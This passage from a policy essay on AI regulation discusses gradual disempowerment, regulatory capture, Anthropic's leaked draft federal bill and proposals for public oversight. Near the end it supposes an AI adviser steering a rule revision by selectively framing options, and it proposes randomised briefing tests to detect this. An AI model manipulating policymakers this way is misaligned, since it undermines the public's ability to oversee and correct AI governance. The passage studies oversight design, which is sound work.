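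Funding creates a similar risk. If five frontier developers paid most of an agency's budget through fees, the agency could lose money by slowing them down. Congress could avoid this by directing the fees into general government funds and setting the agency's budget separately.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The fullest published reply, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still own shares, land and companies. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent. The reply also argues that the small group running the leading states and AI companies could use truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control, and that a group that small could probably agree on how to prevent it. It therefore concludes that power will concentrate in a few hands. It estimates that a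 future in which AI is well aligned but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

These are good reasons to doubt that all of humanity would lose power, but most citizens still could. A regulator that serves only a few hundred owners and officials no longer answers to the public. Owning shares may not help citizens much, since many own few or none. A government that no longer needs its citizens also has less reason to tax AI for their benefit.

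The reply also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might represent their interests better. That may be true, but companies and governments deploy most of the powerful systems, and an AI that faithfully serves a company's board can still work against the company's customers. The proposal to give everyone an AI that represents their political interests would help only if these systems were about as capable as those the government uses.

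Gradual problems give people time to respond, with better evidence and more capable AI to help, as long as those who want to respond still have some leverage. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so rights that depend on this leverage are easier to secure before AI replaces the workers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In these scenarios, feedback always makes things worse, although fear of a technology can also provoke protest, regulation and conflict. Jedlička expects the largest disruptions to come partly from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. The open letter from AI company employees and California's SB 27 fit this prediction better than the idea of a passive public. Kulveit and colleagues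 consider resistance, but argue that companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Opposition makes the outcome less certain, and it will matter most while legislators are still writing the rules.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Regulatory capture is a danger in AI even before a regulator exists, because companies have much of the expertise that legislators need to write the law. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress became public in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the company's name does not appear in the bill's 37 pages.

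The draft covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to those with $500 million in revenue. Outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days. A single federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the thresholds for blocking a release as more than 50 people killed or injured or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are judgements about whose losses matter. A model likely to kill 40 people would fall below them, as would one that wiped out the savings of thousands of families but did less than $1 billion in total damage. The thresholds also would not cover a slow loss of public control over government.

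Under the draft, developers could pay the evaluators. Hashim points out that evaluators could also certify themselves, with no licence or minimum standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

The court procedure also favours the developer. Commerce would have to prove its case, and the judge would not defer to its expertise or to the evaluators' findings. The judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures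 and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this last restriction means the draft would probably weaken existing law.

However, the public also has an interest in court review, as Anthropic's recent experience shows. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026, in its dispute with the Defense Department over being labelled a supply chain risk. That summer, according to the Cato Institute, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models without public explanation, and the company blocked access for all users. A government that can shut down a widely used product without giving reasons has the kind of unchecked power that worries Pettit.

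Congress could address both dangers by letting the government suspend a model immediately and requiring a court to review the decision within days, weighing the harm on both sides. The public would not have to wait for protection, and the government would still have to justify the suspension.

Hashim also credits the draft with better company security provisions than the FRONTIER Act, and with ways to handle automated AI research and models that escape containment. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism. The company's head of federal affairs said the passage on state laws had not been precise enough.

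Dario Amodei gave a fuller defence on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's policy framework in legislative language, and that his team went beyond its task. He said he had not read the result because it was never a serious attempt to pass a bill. He admitted that the text should not have looked like a complete bill and that its limits on state law were too broad.

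Amodei also listed the measures Anthropic will now support. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, they include mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and power to delay or block unsafe releases. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. These measures are much stricter than the October draft, and legislators can hold Anthropic to them when they vote on bills.

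凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO had personally written alternative structures for an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and called the governor about it. Anthropic later promoted laws stricter than California's SB 53 in several other states. The CEO's account of the company's lobbying also led critics to ask why the head of a private AI company was designing the law at all. A year earlier, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

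Anthropic's critics therefore accuse it of seeking both too much regulation and too little. Either could benefit the company, since strict rules might burden smaller rivals and weak ones would spare Anthropic. Its support for tougher state laws suggests it does not simply want weak rules. But motives are hard to establish, and whatever Anthropic intended, the draft would have given developers considerable influence over their own oversight. The request from congressional offices is more worrying because legislators were turning to a company they may soon regulate, as the FAA turned to Boeing.

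Legislators could reduce this dependence by commissioning competing drafts from people with no stake in the companies and by publishing who wrote which passages. They would also have to be careful about AI advice, because an aide who asks Claude to assess Anthropic's draft is consulting a product of the company that wrote the draft. The assessment might be fair, but the aide can't verify that by asking Claude.

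### Whose values count and how they may change

In *Recursive Meta-Governance* (2026), Kipkalya proposes a mathematical way to protect institutions from such drift. Higher-level institutions would govern lower-level systems, including AI agents, under formal rules that adapt as those systems change. Kipkalya claims to prove that this arrangement stays aligned "under bounded capability growth" and that hostile coalitions cannot corrupt it. The paper supports these claims with simple simulations and conceptual case studies, including one of the EU's AI Act.

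Kipkalya starts from AI that rapidly surpasses its regulators, but the guarantee that alignment survives holds only if something limits how far or how fast capabilities grow. It therefore doesn't cover the hardest case, in which growth has no such limit. A pacing law might provide a limit, but regulators would have to measure capability growth, and those measurements are still imprecise even at a single company. The proof also requires an institution that was aligned to begin with and someone to state the public's values precisely enough for a formal rule.

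Which public a regulator should answer to is a political question. LaCroix asks whom an aligned system serves, and the same question applies to its regulator. An agency in California answers to Californians, but an AI system that escapes from a Californian laboratory could harm people in Kenya or Brazil, who can't vote in California. The people who bear the consequences of a decision have the strongest claim to influence it, and they often far outnumber the electorate. The agency can't give them all a vote, but it can publish the reasons for its decisions in a form outsiders can assess, accept evidence from abroad and share incident reports with other governments.

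Rost cites research in which principles that members of the public had agreed on guided an AI system's behaviour as effectively as principles written by experts. That is encouraging for public participation, but someone still has to choose the participants and settle their disagreements. An agency could do both openly by drawing participants at random, paying them and publishing minority views.

The public's values will also change, and so will the facts behind a rule. After a serious accident, people may accept less risk. In comments on a draft policy report for California, LawAI warned that a legal threshold can end up covering models that need no special attention and missing others that do. Provisions for updating a law tend to drop out of bills unless someone champions them, and LawAI noted that the final version of SB 1047 had very few. A fixed rule is harder for an AI system to influence,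 but it may no longer protect what people care about.

An AI adviser could steer a revision without saying anything false, by choosing which options to mention, which risks to describe vividly and which objections to answer first. An agency could test for this by having human experts brief one randomly chosen group of 500 citizens and an AI system brief another, then asking both groups whether they would accept a year's delay in AI development to halve the risk of a serious accident.

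Suppose 60 percent of each group accepts the delay at first. After the briefings, 55 percent of the first group still do, but only 40 percent of the second, which the AI briefed. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce such a difference, so the agency would know that the choice of adviser matters. The difference would not prove manipulation, since the AI may have explained the benefits of speed better. The agency could then examine what each group heard and ask whether people still held their new view after hearing the best reply to it. Comparing two AI systems would be a weaker test, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

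If officials and citizens record what they want before they consult an AI system, everyone can later see what changed and ask why. The agency could then make any change that relied on AI advice expire, perhaps after a year, unless elected representatives vote to keep it. Advice that had shifted the agency's priorities would have to persuade a different group of people, who could hear from its critics first.

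People outside the agency also need a way to reopen a decision, since officials seldom volunteer to review their own. In the EU, national parliaments with a third of the votes can make the Commission reconsider a proposal, but they have only eight weeks to object. A law on AI oversight could give a similar right to a set number of legislators or citizens, with more time to use it. The officials responsible would then have to defend the decision in person and answer questions without an AI system's help. If none of them could, the objectors would have good reason to think nobody at the agency had really made the decision.
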